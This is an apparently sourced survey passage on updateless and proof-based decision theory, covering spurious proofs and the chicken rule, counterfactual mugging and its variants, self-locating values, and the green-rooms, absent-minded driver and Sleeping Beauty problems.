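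The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities. Another comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagines a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent's estimator gives 99% probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, so both statements are true. Checking how often the estimator gives high probability to falsehoods would therefore not have revealed the fault. This is a problem for Dai's mathematical intuition, since a designer would naturally want to test it by its accuracy.

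### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's 2011 repair adds one rule at the start of the agent's program. If the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately. Forum members call this "playing chicken with the universe".

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, used the rule to get a clean result. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of some statement stops only if there is one, so the oracle also settles what is provable, with no limit on the length of proofs. Slepnev's agent uses it with a formal system S, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic:

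1. If S proves agent() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a value u such that S proves "agent() = a implies world() = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest value.

In Newcomb's problem, S proves from the world program alone that one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing was worth $42. One-boxing would then imply two different payoffs, so S would prove that the agent does not one-box. The first step would then make the agent one-box at once, and S would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if S is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths. The agent therefore has only the two correct values to compare, and it takes one box. With a sound S the first step never triggers, but its presence in the code prevents S from proving what the agent will do.

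The earlier algorithm required the programmer to pick an arbitrary maximum proof length. The oracle agent needs no such constant. It also satisfies a definition of success, which is to take whichever action S proves to be best, if there is one.

Because oracles do not exist, *A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a version that an ordinary computer could run in principle. The agent searches until it has proved at least one value for every action, and notes the length L of the longest proof it used. It then searches all proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10^L, for a proof that it will not take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. In a simple problem, if an action had a spurious value, the longer search would also find its genuine one. Together, the two values would prove that the agent does not take the action, so the agent would take it. By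 the same reasoning as before, a sound system can't have proved the spurious value. The method fails if spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than genuine ones, and placing a long enough calculation before the $10 would presumably create such a gap.

Benson-Tilsen shows that agents that know their own search order have little alternative to the chicken rule. Such an agent's action depends only on the true payoffs and on the first value it tries for each action. The only order that guarantees the best action for all possible payoffs begins with the highest possible value for every action. This amounts to playing chicken, because if the agent could prove that it would not take an action, it would also "prove" that the action had the highest possible value. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) adapts Slepnev's agent to a logic with a symbol for "it is provable that". There the agent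 can search from the best outcome downwards and needs no separate chicken rule.

Benson-Tilsen is nevertheless uneasy about the rule, which makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code, so the rule may not be reflectively consistent, even though the theory that depends on it is meant to be. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* considers an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose, so that a brain scan can reveal in advance that it will choose the 5. If the agent accepted the scan as proof, the rule would make it choose the 10, and the scan would be wrong. The rule is easiest to accept when the agent cannot see such a scan.

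The chicken rule can also make the agent misjudge its options. Let action 2 pay $5, and let action 1 pay $10 unless S proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it pays nothing. If S is sound, an agent that took action 1 would get $10. But S can prove, by another use of Löb's theorem, that Slepnev's oracle agent would take action 1 only if the rule had triggered. S therefore proves that action 1 pays nothing, and the agent takes action 2 for $5. The agent judges action 1 by the possible worlds in which it takes that action, and in all of them the rule has triggered.

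Another natural idea is to trust whichever implication has the shortest proof. Slepnev reports that members of a decision theory mailing list had considered this, and that adjusting the formal system to lengthen particular proofs could defeat it. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs a case in which the shorter proof gives the wrong answer. The paper finds no good logical equivalent of the surgery that CDT and TDT perform on causal diagrams.

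### What happens to observations

A proof-searching agent would be left in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker if it learned in the obvious way, by adding what it observes to its axioms. Suppose the driver is a perfect predictor, and the agent's axioms say that she picks it up if and only if it would pay in town. If the agent adds "she picked me up", it can prove that it will pay, and therefore that it will not refuse. It can then prove that refusing implies anything, including unlimited wealth. An agent with the chicken rule refuses as soon as it proves that it won't. The driver foresees this and doesn't pick it up. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because the driver predicts what the agent would do given the axiom "she picked me up", which is false when she leaves it behind.

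Ambient decision theory therefore keeps observations out of the axioms. Nesov describes the agent as "unconditionally making a single conditional choice". The agent chooses a small program that takes observations as input. In counterfactual mugging, agent() returns either "if heads, pay" or "if heads, refuse". If the world program returns the average over the two results of the toss, the agent proves that the first program is worth $4,950 and the second $0. It returns the first, which pays the $100 if the coin lands heads. This is the whole-policy choice of UDT 1.1 in another form. Observations determine what the chosen program does, and they may affect which parts of it the agent works out first, but the agent doesn't use them to rank programs.

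### Preference as a definition

In October 2010, Nesov dropped the requirement that the world be a program. The agent starts from a formal theory, such as arithmetic or set theory, and adds two symbols defined by axioms, A for its actual action and U for the actual utility. The axioms for A describe the agent, and Nesov calls the axioms for U the agent's *preference*. As before, the agent looks for theorems of the form "A = a implies U = u". This search doesn't require U to be the output of a computation, so an agent could in principle care about any mathematical structure that axioms can describe.

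U is a number, and two definitions of the same number can express very different preferences. For an agent that one-boxes, world() returns 1,000,000, and so does a program whose only instruction is to return 1,000,000. An agent with the second program as its preference has nothing to decide, because every action leads to the same result. Slepnev uses a similar point to defend the 2012 algorithm, whose proof of correctness may break if someone replaces the world program with a logically equivalent one. Programs without inputs are logically equivalent whenever they return the same value, and a decision theory should not treat all such programs alike.

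Dai's agent needs a list of world programs and a utility function over their histories, while Nesov's needs only the definition of U and derives the possible worlds by proof. Each theorem "A = a implies U = u" describes the world that would result from action a. A function F counts as the agent's utility function if the agent can prove that F(A) = U and prove the value of F(a) for each possible action a. Only one such function exists over the possible actions, because if two disagreed about a, then A = a would imply a contradiction.

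*Controlling Constant Programs* had already concluded from this reasoning that an agent need only value the actual world, and that worlds that do not happen only appear to have value because of how the agent reasons about the actual one. This answers the complaint that updateless agents care about imaginary people and sums of money, but someone still has to decide whether U averages over both results of the mugger's coin. A critic who thinks only the heads branch matters will define U differently. Writing axioms for what a person cares about is also no easier than listing programs, and if the axioms do not describe a program, there may be no general method for deriving what they imply about each action.

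### What the proofs still can't do

The main advantage over TDT is that nobody has to specify by hand which computations depend on which. Drescher and Yudkowsky could not agree on when one computation depends on another, whereas an ambient agent derives the dependence from the definitions it is given. The approach also partly answers Schwarz's complaint that functional decision theory has no method for reasoning from an impossible supposition. In a proof search, such a supposition is an ordinary premise, and what would happen is whatever the agent can deduce from it. Spurious proofs show that this definition does not always match what people mean by "what would happen", but it can at least be tested.

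All the successes so far are in small, tidy problems. Slepnev calls the original algorithm completely impractical and suggests that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from outside, for example by reading books on game theory, rather than search for them. The agent also needs a provable value for every action, which it often won't have when other players are involved. Two identical programs with identical payoffs can prove that they will act alike and so cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the discussion of the oracle model, Slepnev rated the case of different programs as moderately difficult and reported having "no foothold at all" on the case of players with different payoffs. An agent that can compute much more than its predictor also causes problems, even in Newcomb's problem.

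Realistic agents will also have to act on guesses about facts they have no time to prove. Benson-Tilsen describes a probabilistic version in which the agent assigns probabilities to complete theories of the world, conditions on "my algorithm always follows policy π", and picks the π with the highest expected utility. The problem of spurious proofs then reappears as a division by zero, because the conditional probability is undefined if the agent is already certain that it will not follow π. The counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action with probability zero, but in the best-developed framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal amount.

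A commenter on the oracle model proposed giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is ever ruled out. Slepnev answered that this works only if all copies of the agent deviate together. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem normally takes both boxes, and the agent and the predictor's simulation of it deviate independently. When the agent takes one box by accident, the simulation will almost always have taken two, so one-boxing looks worth about $0 and the agent keeps taking both. If they deviated together, one-boxing would look worth $1,000,000, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners in separate cells have no reason to deviate at the same time.

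## Why honour a commitment to worlds that did not happen

A UDT agent pays the mugger because its preferences still give weight to the tails branch after the coin has landed heads. An agent whose preferences gave that branch no weight could run the same algorithm and keep its $100. The algorithms of the updateless theories therefore do not explain why anyone should want to give the tails branch weight.

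According to LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging, the dispute is only about agents who had not already committed to paying when the coin was tossed. Such an agent may learn of the offer and the result at the same time.

Two common arguments for paying don't persuade such an agent. The first is that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed tails. The agent accepts this but denies that it matters now. The second is that payers do better on average, but that average includes the tails branch, and whether that branch should count is the point in dispute. A refuser can even cite Yudkowsky's slogan that rational agents should win, since refusers end up with more money than payers when the coin lands heads. In Newcomb's problem, the slogan supports one-boxers, who end up with a million dollars.

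### Who gets the gain

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski (2018) distinguishes *all-upside* from *mixed-upside* cases. In all-upside cases, the agent making the choice is itself better off if it chooses as its earlier self would have wanted. Demski's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate its predictor. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist.

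A commenter objected that different possible selves gain and lose in both kinds of case. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment is definitely an improvement in how it rules out some possible worlds. A mixed-upside commitment is a gamble, and whether it is a good one depends on the prior.

By this test, Parfit's hitchhiker is all-upside if the driver never makes a mistake. Payers live and refusers die, so paying is the better policy whatever the probabilities. In the mugging, refusers are $100 ahead on heads and payers are $10,000 ahead on tails, so paying looks better only when the two results are weighted by their probabilities. Demski points out that a theory can get the all-upside cases right without recommending payment in the mixed-upside ones, so paying the driver does not by itself commit someone to paying the mugger.

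### A toss that payers win either way

Chris Leong and Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, independently proposed a symmetric version of counterfactual mugging called the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 whichever way it lands. The predictor then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

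| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The agent on heads and the agent on tails are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves $100 by refusing to pay, whatever the other would do, but both are better off if both would pay than if both would refuse.

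People who refuse the ordinary mugger often argue that an agent should consider only the branches consistent with what it knows. The symmetric game looks like a counterexample. An agent that sees heads and then ignores what it would have done on tails ends up with nothing. The same happens if it sees tails, so bad luck does not explain the result.

However, an agent can pay in this game while caring only about the branch it is in. On heads, whether it receives the $10,000 in that branch depends on a forecast of what it would have done on tails. If the agent reasons the same way after either result, paying now correlates with a favourable forecast, just as cooperating correlates with the twin's cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma. EDT and TDT agents can therefore pay without giving any weight to the tails branch. In the original mugging, paying on heads brings no money in the heads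 branch, so an agent can consistently refuse there and pay in the symmetric game.

One response is to make the two requests different, for example $100 on heads and $200 on tails, so that the agent can no longer assume it would give the same answer to both. Someone who always pays still ends up $9,900 or $9,800 ahead. But with $10,000 at stake, the extra $100 is a poor reason to expect a different answer. The game is a good argument against ignoring what one would have done in other circumstances, but it gives no reason to sacrifice money in the actual world for the sake of another world.

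A side bet can turn the ordinary mugging into something similar. Suppose that before the toss, an agent that would pay the mugger bets $5,050 on heads at even odds. On heads, the agent wins $5,050 and pays the mugger $100. On tails, the agent loses $5,050 and receives $10,000. The agent gains $4,950 either way, while an agent that would refuse to pay can't guarantee a profit with any bet at even odds. But the bet has to be placed before the toss, when the agent could have committed to paying instead.

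### If the other branch is real

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai proposes including every mathematical structure by default, which suggests one reason to pay. If all these structures physically exist, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, every branch is equally real. The agent acts in all of them at once, giving up $100 in one world to secure $10,000 in another.

Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, asks what could persuade someone who does not already follow UDT to act as if they did. Stastny focuses particularly on agents "born into" a problem, who had no earlier chance to commit. Concern for other worlds can persuade these agents if they are confident enough that the other branch exists. An EDT or TDT agent with this concern can pay without changing its decision theory. A CDT agent would still refuse, because its act has no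 causal effect in the other branch.

Suppose the agent cares equally about both branches, the predictor is perfect, and p is the probability that the tails branch exists. Paying is then worth −$100 + p × $10,000, which is positive whenever p is above 1%. The agent should therefore pay even if it is fairly confident that there is only one world.

This is a good practical argument, but it assumes that the other world did happen, so it doesn't answer the original question. It also requires the agent to be impartial. An agent that wants money only for itself has no more reason to enrich a double in another branch than to enrich a stranger. Stastny adds that the argument fails if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because pi is the same in every world.

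The agent might also wonder whether it is the predictor's simulation. If it is, the real coin landed tails, and paying earns the real agent $10,000. This reasoning works for agents born into the problem and even for CDT agents. If the agent cares as much about the real agent's money as about its own, the chance of being a simulation needs to be only about 1% for paying to be worthwhile.

Stastny considers this approach messy. The mugging is supposed to involve an honest predictor, but this one has told its simulation that the coin landed heads. A coarse simulation that uses little compute might not give the same answer as the agent. The predictor could also give the simulation different goals. For example, it could test the reasoning of an agent that wants paperclips by simulating a version that wants staplers, and neither would want to help the other.

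### The prior as a measure of concern

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four readings of the weights that a prior gives to possible worlds. In the mugging, they differ in what becomes of the tails branch:

| What the weights measure | The tails branch after the agent sees heads |
|---|---|
| Belief about which world is the only real one | It was never real |
| Belief about which of many real worlds the agent is in | It is real, but the agent is not in it |
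| How real each world is | It is as real as before |
| How much the agent cares about each of many real worlds | The agent can care about it as much as before |

Dai found all four readings arbitrary. Before any observation, the weights should express complete ignorance, yet any particular set of weights contains information. For example, one proposal weights each world by the chance that a universal computer, given random input, would produce it. But there are many universal computers, and someone completely ignorant has no reason to pick one. Dai leaned towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He recognised that this might only move the difficulty to the already hard problem of what people value.

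The fourth reading gives the agent a direct reason to pay. When it sees heads, the agent learns which world it is in, and this need not change what it cares about. A parent with children in two cities still cares about both after arriving in one of the cities. But both children exist, so someone who thinks the coin had only one result will not find the comparison persuasive.

Garrabrant takes a similar view in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*. If a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, Garrabrant cares nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. Garrabrant argues that this does not have to imply, as it seems to, that people with different probabilities merely care about different things and so cannot be mistaken.

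Philosophers of physics have discussed a related idea in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch. This makes it hard to say what probabilities measure. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that a rational agent should care about all her future branches, and that the probabilities can measure how much she cares about each. Her argument gives limited support for paying, because the tails branch is in the agent's future only before the toss, and the mugger asks for money afterwards.

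A commenter asked Dai why, if the weights only reflect how much people care about each world, they shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds in which everything goes their way. Dai replied that people do care about the other worlds, and that they have the same reason not to switch priors as not to change their utility function so that every outcome is infinitely good. He also asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds exist, would put all their money into lottery tickets. Someone who would refuse seems to care more about worlds with simple, regular laws already. Dai's reply explains why an agent with this view can behave sensibly, but it doesn't show that people's ordinary beliefs about a coin are really a kind of concern.

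Preferences about what would have happened can at least be coherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) considers utilities that depend on what each available decision would have led to, as well as on what actually happened. It proves that such preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for expected-utility maximisation, as long as the description of each outcome includes what the alternatives would have led to. The result does not involve predictors, and it leaves open whether anyone ought to have such preferences.

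### Loyalty to one's past self

Another approach is for an agent to keep an ordinary decision theory but resolve, once and for all, to act as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting, including in problems it has not yet thought of. Stastny calls an agent that starts with decision theory X and makes this resolution "Son of X".

On this view, updateless theories can be read as accounts of which commitments are worth making, which is a separate question from which acts are rational. A defender of CDT could hold that paying the mugger is irrational once the coin has landed heads and still want to become someone who would pay. The agent's reason for paying is then something like loyalty to its past self. People do this on a small scale when they decide at night to get up early, and then get up even though they no longer want to.

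The approach requires few new assumptions, but it doesn't help an agent that meets the mugger before making the resolution, since, as Stastny points out, that agent has no earlier commitment to honour. Even after making the resolution, Son of CDT refuses to pay if the predictor made its forecast earlier, just as a CDT agent that rewrites itself still two-boxes against earlier forecasts. Son of EDT may pay in that case, because its resolution is evidence about the forecast. This difference rarely matters for humans, because nobody is likely to have modelled them accurately enough to foresee whether they would make such a resolution.

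People who have heard of counterfactual mugging have good reason to resolve now to pay in any future case, because they are already thinking ahead. But this reason does not apply to an agent who is already facing a mugging and had no time to prepare.

Reflective consistency leads to a similar impasse. An updating agent that expects a mugging would want to turn itself into one that pays. A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes from this that studying updating theories is a waste of time, because an AI would not keep them for long. Demski, in *Understanding Trust* (2025), likewise considers a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. But an updating agent that has already seen heads does not want to become one that pays this mugger.

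DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, denies that an updating agent is inconsistent, because it has different options when it can commit than when it cannot. If it can commit and sees a benefit in doing so, it will. If the opportunity never came or has passed, it chooses among the remaining actions by what it now believes.

### Paying because the policy prescribes it

Some people hold that an agent should pay simply because the best policy prescribes it. DiGiovanni calls this view *normative updatelessness*, the principle that decisions should be optimal according to some prior and that this requirement needs no deeper justification.

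An agent that accepts the principle can be thought of as a deontologist, someone who judges an act by whether it follows the right rule rather than by its consequences. The agent believes that only the heads world is real and cares about no other. Its only aim is to choose the act that scores highest on a fixed function, which its builder installed before the toss. The function still gives the tails branch a weight of one half, but the agent no longer treats that number as a belief, only as part of the definition of the right act. After paying, the agent is satisfied because it has done the right thing in the actual world.

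Strictly speaking, nobody can mug such an agent. It gives up dollars, but doing the right thing already gives it all the utility it could have. The agent could not give up *utility* even if a predictor asked it to.

This picture helps explain the agent's behaviour without assuming that other worlds exist. It also explains the builder's choice, since the builder did not know how the coin would land and expected to gain $4,950. But it gives the agent no reason to pay beyond the way it was made, and a person who was not made that way has no reason to copy it. DiGiovanni accepts that people who find the principle compelling are not making a mistake, but does not see why an agent should decide from a point of view it no longer occupies.

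People can also arrive at UDT by rejecting each alternative for failing in some problem. Stastny doubts that the mugging can be used to reject alternatives in this way, because whether payers or refusers "win" depends on whether the tails branch counts. Stastny thinks a better reason to reject updating is the trouble that updating agents have with evidence about their own existence.

### Which prior, and from when?

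An agent that chooses the best policy according to a prior needs to know which prior to use. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one commenter suggested taking the predictor's beliefs into account. Demski replied that reflective consistency requires the agent to use its own, and that some muggings are bad deals. For example, a predictor might ask for $10 and say that it would have given the agent $1,000,000 in some other world. If the agent's prior gave that world a one-in-a-million chance, the prize would have an expected value of only $1, and the agent should refuse however likely the predictor thought that world was.

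The prior also has to cover predictors that the agent does not meet. Suppose a box contains either the ordinary mugger or, with probability p, an "anti-mugger" who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the ordinary mugger. Payers expect (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusers expect p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. If p is 40%, a UDT agent refuses even when it opens the box and finds the ordinary mugger, because it still counts the possibility that the box held the anti-mugger. Nobody knows how common the two types would be in reality, so the verdict in the standard mugging partly depends on stipulating that there are no anti-muggers.

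An agent that never revises its weights may also have to pay repeatedly for one unlucky coin toss. If the mugger returns every week with the same offer, based on the same toss, the agent still uses its prior probability of one half for tails. By that prior, each payment has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays every time. After a year it has lost $5,200, with no prospect of getting anything back.

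The starting moment matters as much as the weights. If the agent learned the result of the toss on Monday and the mugger arrives on Friday, the agent should pay according to its beliefs on Sunday but not according to those on Wednesday. In a more extreme version, the toss took place a million years ago, and the opposite result would have led the predictor to make the sky green. Since everyone has always seen a blue sky, no human was ever in a position to gain by committing to pay, and loyalty to a past self gives no reason to pay.

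There is still an argument for paying in the blue-sky case. If the sky had turned green, the people who now live under a blue sky would never have existed, but the predictor could still have worked out what they would have done. These merely possible people would reason, "I am having experiences, so I must be real, and the other branch is not." They would then refuse to pay, and the real, green-sky people would lose the prize. People under the blue sky reason in the same way, so if this reasoning leads to such losses, they should not rely on it either. Accepting the argument means setting aside even the evidence of one's own existence. Many people will think this goes too far, since they are surer of their own existence than of anything else.

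### Values that refer to oneself

Most people care more about themselves than about others. Such values are *self-locating*, or *indexical*, because they refer to "me", "here" and "now" and cannot be stated just by describing the world. Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, considers three ways to design a selfish agent:

- It could value its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.
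- It could have fixed values that include a detailed description of itself.
- It could start by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

The first and third designs refuse to pay the mugger, and neither is reflectively consistent. The second is consistent, but people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

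Dai illustrates the inconsistency with an agent about to be copied. One copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants that copy to choose the two units, but a copy that values only its own perceptions will choose the one unit for itself. The agent would therefore want to change its values before it is copied.

An AI of the third type would freeze its current values, turning itself into the second type. Dai thought a person might instead decide that the narrowing of their concern was a mistake and try to reverse it. Someone who reversed it all the way back to before their first observation would no longer be selfish. A person might also keep their selfish values and accept the inconsistency. Dai did not know which of these to recommend.

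In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai concedes that UDT "solves" the inconsistency only by assuming that the agent has no self-locating values. This limits what the mugging can show. The mugging is usually described as a choice about money for oneself. If "oneself" means the person who has just seen heads, UDT cannot represent the agent's values. If it includes the person who would have seen tails, the agent already cares about the other branch.

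A comment under DiGiovanni's post argues that agents that can rewrite themselves would probably fix their priors early on, so nearly all decisions in the history of the universe might come from agents without self-locating values. It seems odd that so few agents would have such values if they are correct, but the commenter suggests that there may be nothing wrong with this and that humans may simply be among the few. This seems reasonable, since an agent's decision to lock in its values is weak evidence about what other agents should value.

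### Declining to care, or caring less

The simplest objection to paying is that the tails branch, in DiGiovanni's words, "simply doesn't exist". An agent can give that branch full weight before the toss and none afterwards. A critic can point out that such an agent would pay in advance to change its later behaviour, but the agent can accept this as a consequence of caring only about what is real. The criticism succeeds only if it is irrational to stop caring about a branch on learning that it did not happen, and neither the average winnings nor the symmetric game establishes that.

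An agent could also care about worlds in which its present self does not exist, but less than it cares about the world it is in. Let w be the weight it gives the tails branch after seeing heads, where 1 means equal concern and 0 means none. With a perfect predictor and a fair coin, it pays $100 for a prize of b dollars whenever w × b is greater than 100. Any w above 0.01 is enough for the usual $10,000 prize, but a $101 prize requires a w above about 0.99. Paying in the standard version is therefore little evidence of how much an agent cares about the other branch, since even slight concern is enough.

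A similar proposal keeps the agent's concern for others fixed but lets its concern for itself change with what it observes. This seems closer to how people feel, but neither compromise fully removes the inconsistency. Before the toss, an agent that cares equally about both branches wants to be one that pays if the prize is above $100. If w falls to 0.5 when it sees heads, it refuses to pay if the prize is below $200.

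Giving less weight to worlds without oneself causes another problem when the agent's policy affects whether it exists. Suppose a predictor creates an agent only if it forecasts that the agent will press a button, and the world is worth 10 units of utility either way. With w at 0.5, the agent scores the world where it exists at 10 and the other at 5, so it presses the button. Subtracting 20 from every utility makes no difference in ordinary expected-utility theory, because only the gaps between utilities matter. But here the scores become −10 and −5, so the agent no longer presses. To use the half-way position in such cases, someone would have to decide which worlds count as better than nothing.

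## Copies and forgetting: can an updating agent still follow the best policy?

In most of the problems so far, planning and updating conflict because a predictor links the agent's policy to something else. The same conflict arises without a predictor if the agent faces one choice several times, either because someone has copied the agent or because it forgets having chosen before. These cases also suggest a way to reconcile planning and updating, because an agent that does not know which of several identical choosers it is may have a reason, given its updated beliefs, to follow the best policy.

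### The green rooms

Yudkowsky posed the following dilemma in 2009. Someone tosses a coin and makes 20 copies of a person. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter then offers a deal to every copy in a green room. If they all accept, each green-room copy receives $1 and each red-room copy loses $3. The copies care equally about one another's money. (Yudkowsky used an unknown digit of pi instead of a coin, which does not affect the sums.)

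The deal is worth 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 on heads and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth

½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20,

so refusing is better. But a copy that wakes in a green room has evidence about the coin. Nine in ten copies see green on heads and one in ten on tails, so the updated probability of heads is 90%. Accepting now looks worth

0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60.

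All the green-room copies reason this way, so they accept and the group loses $20 on average. Yudkowsky concluded that agents expecting such deals would rewrite themselves not to update on where they wake up. The same conflict arises however the copies feel about each other. For example, if accepting creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, agents that want only paperclips value the deal at −1 paperclips beforehand and +0.6 in a green room.

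It does not depend on copying either. A forum member replaced the copies with 20 people who each draw a marble from a bucket, which holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or the reverse. Anyone who draws green should be 90% sure that the bucket is mostly green, so the update is hard to fault. The conflict arises because 18 people answer in one case and 2 in the other, and they all answer alike. If the experimenter instead asks just one randomly chosen person, and only if that person drew green, a policy of accepting is worth ½ × 0.9 × $12 − ½ × 0.1 × $52 = $2.80, and planning and updating agree.

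The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should count only its share of the responsibility, one eighteenth on heads and one half on tails. Accepting is then worth 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2, so the copies refuse. The shares cancel the update because 0.9/18 equals 0.1/2. Yudkowsky disliked this but was also uneasy about giving up the update, because an agent that never updates on its own existence seems unable to rule out being a "Boltzmann brain", a momentary mind formed by chance out of random particles. Dai replied that a UDT agent does not have to rule this out, because it chooses for both the chance brain and the ordinary one, and nearly all the good its choice can do is near the ordinary one.

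### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a simpler problem in 1997. A driver has to take the second exit off a highway to get home. Getting home is worth 4 to her, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. She cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether she has already passed one. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that only her poor memory links her two choices.

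If she continues with probability p at each exit, the trip is worth

4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The best policy, worth 4/3, is to continue with probability 2/3, for example by rolling a die.

Now suppose she has adopted this policy and sees an exit. She reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three in five of her arrivals are at the first. She therefore gives the first exit a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.6. A CDT driver treats her choice at the other exit as fixed and compares:

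- leaving now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- continuing now: 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

They are equally good, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. *The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the problem contains no paradox. A policy is *stable* if an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain from doing something else on a single occasion.

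Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, finds this unsatisfying. The driver is indifferent between all her options only if she is already certain that she continues with probability 2/3, but it is unclear what could make an indifferent driver certain of that. Dai, in the LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, notes that the approach gives no answer to a driver who cannot randomise. If she expects always to continue, she gives each exit a credence of one half, so leaving looks worth 2 and continuing 1. If she expects always to leave, she must be at the first exit, and continuing looks worth 4. Neither policy is stable, though always continuing is plainly the better of the two. Dai asks why the driver should not work out the best plan again at each exit and follow it, which is in effect what UDT does.

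### Counting the same choice twice

Piccione and Rubinstein found a paradox because their driver updates and also treats her choice as settling what she does at both exits. With her credence in the first exit held at 0.6, she values continuing with probability p at

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where she expects 1.8. She would therefore switch from 2/3 to 1/3, but her actual average payoff would be 1.

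The second exit appears twice in this sum, in the second term as the exit where she might be now, and in the first term as the exit she will come to later. The first exit appears only once. Leaving is right at the second exit, so the extra weight pushes her towards leaving.

She also based her credence of 0.6 on the assumption that she continues with probability p = 2/3. If she lets her credence vary with her choice of p, it becomes 1/(1 + p), and the best value of p appears to be about 0.53.

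| How she reasons at an exit | Chance of continuing | What she expects | Average value of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the best policy by the prior | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Updates and holds her other choice fixed | 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Updates, keeps the credence at 0.6 and varies both choices | 1/3 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Updates and varies the credence and both choices | about 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |

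Milano and Perea defend 0.53, arguing that it follows from proper updating and that only a driver who chooses it is safe from a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. A commenter under Dai's post argues, apparently correctly for the original problem, that the formula behind 0.53 gives a fair price for bets offered separately at every exit. But the formula averages over arrivals at exits, and a trip past the first exit includes two arrivals and pays only once. A driver who cares about how her trips end loses about 0.06 per trip by following it.

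The green-room copies make the same mistake. Their 90% already reflects that nine times as many copies see green on heads as on tails. When each copy then treats its answer as the whole group's answer, it counts those copies again.

A CDT copy avoids this by treating only its own answer as open. Its acceptance matters only if the other green-room copies accept too. If each of them accepts with probability p, accepting rather than refusing gains it

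0.9 × 12 × p¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52 × p.

If the others always refuse, accepting gains the agent nothing, so it may as well refuse. If they always accept, accepting gains it $5.60, so it accepts. Universal refusal, worth $0, and universal acceptance, worth −$20, are therefore both stable. A CDT agent that updates can follow the best policy here, but CDT also permits a far worse one.

### Halfers and thirders

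The driver's credence of 0.6 is open to dispute. The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets out the two leading rules:

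- Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world. Within a world, she reasons as if she were a random pick from the observers in her *reference class*, the group she counts herself among. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 and is called a halfer.
- Under the *self-indication assumption*, she reasons as if she were a random pick from all the observers who might exist. Worlds with more observers gain probability. The three possible wakings are equally likely, so she gives heads 1/3 and is called a thirder.

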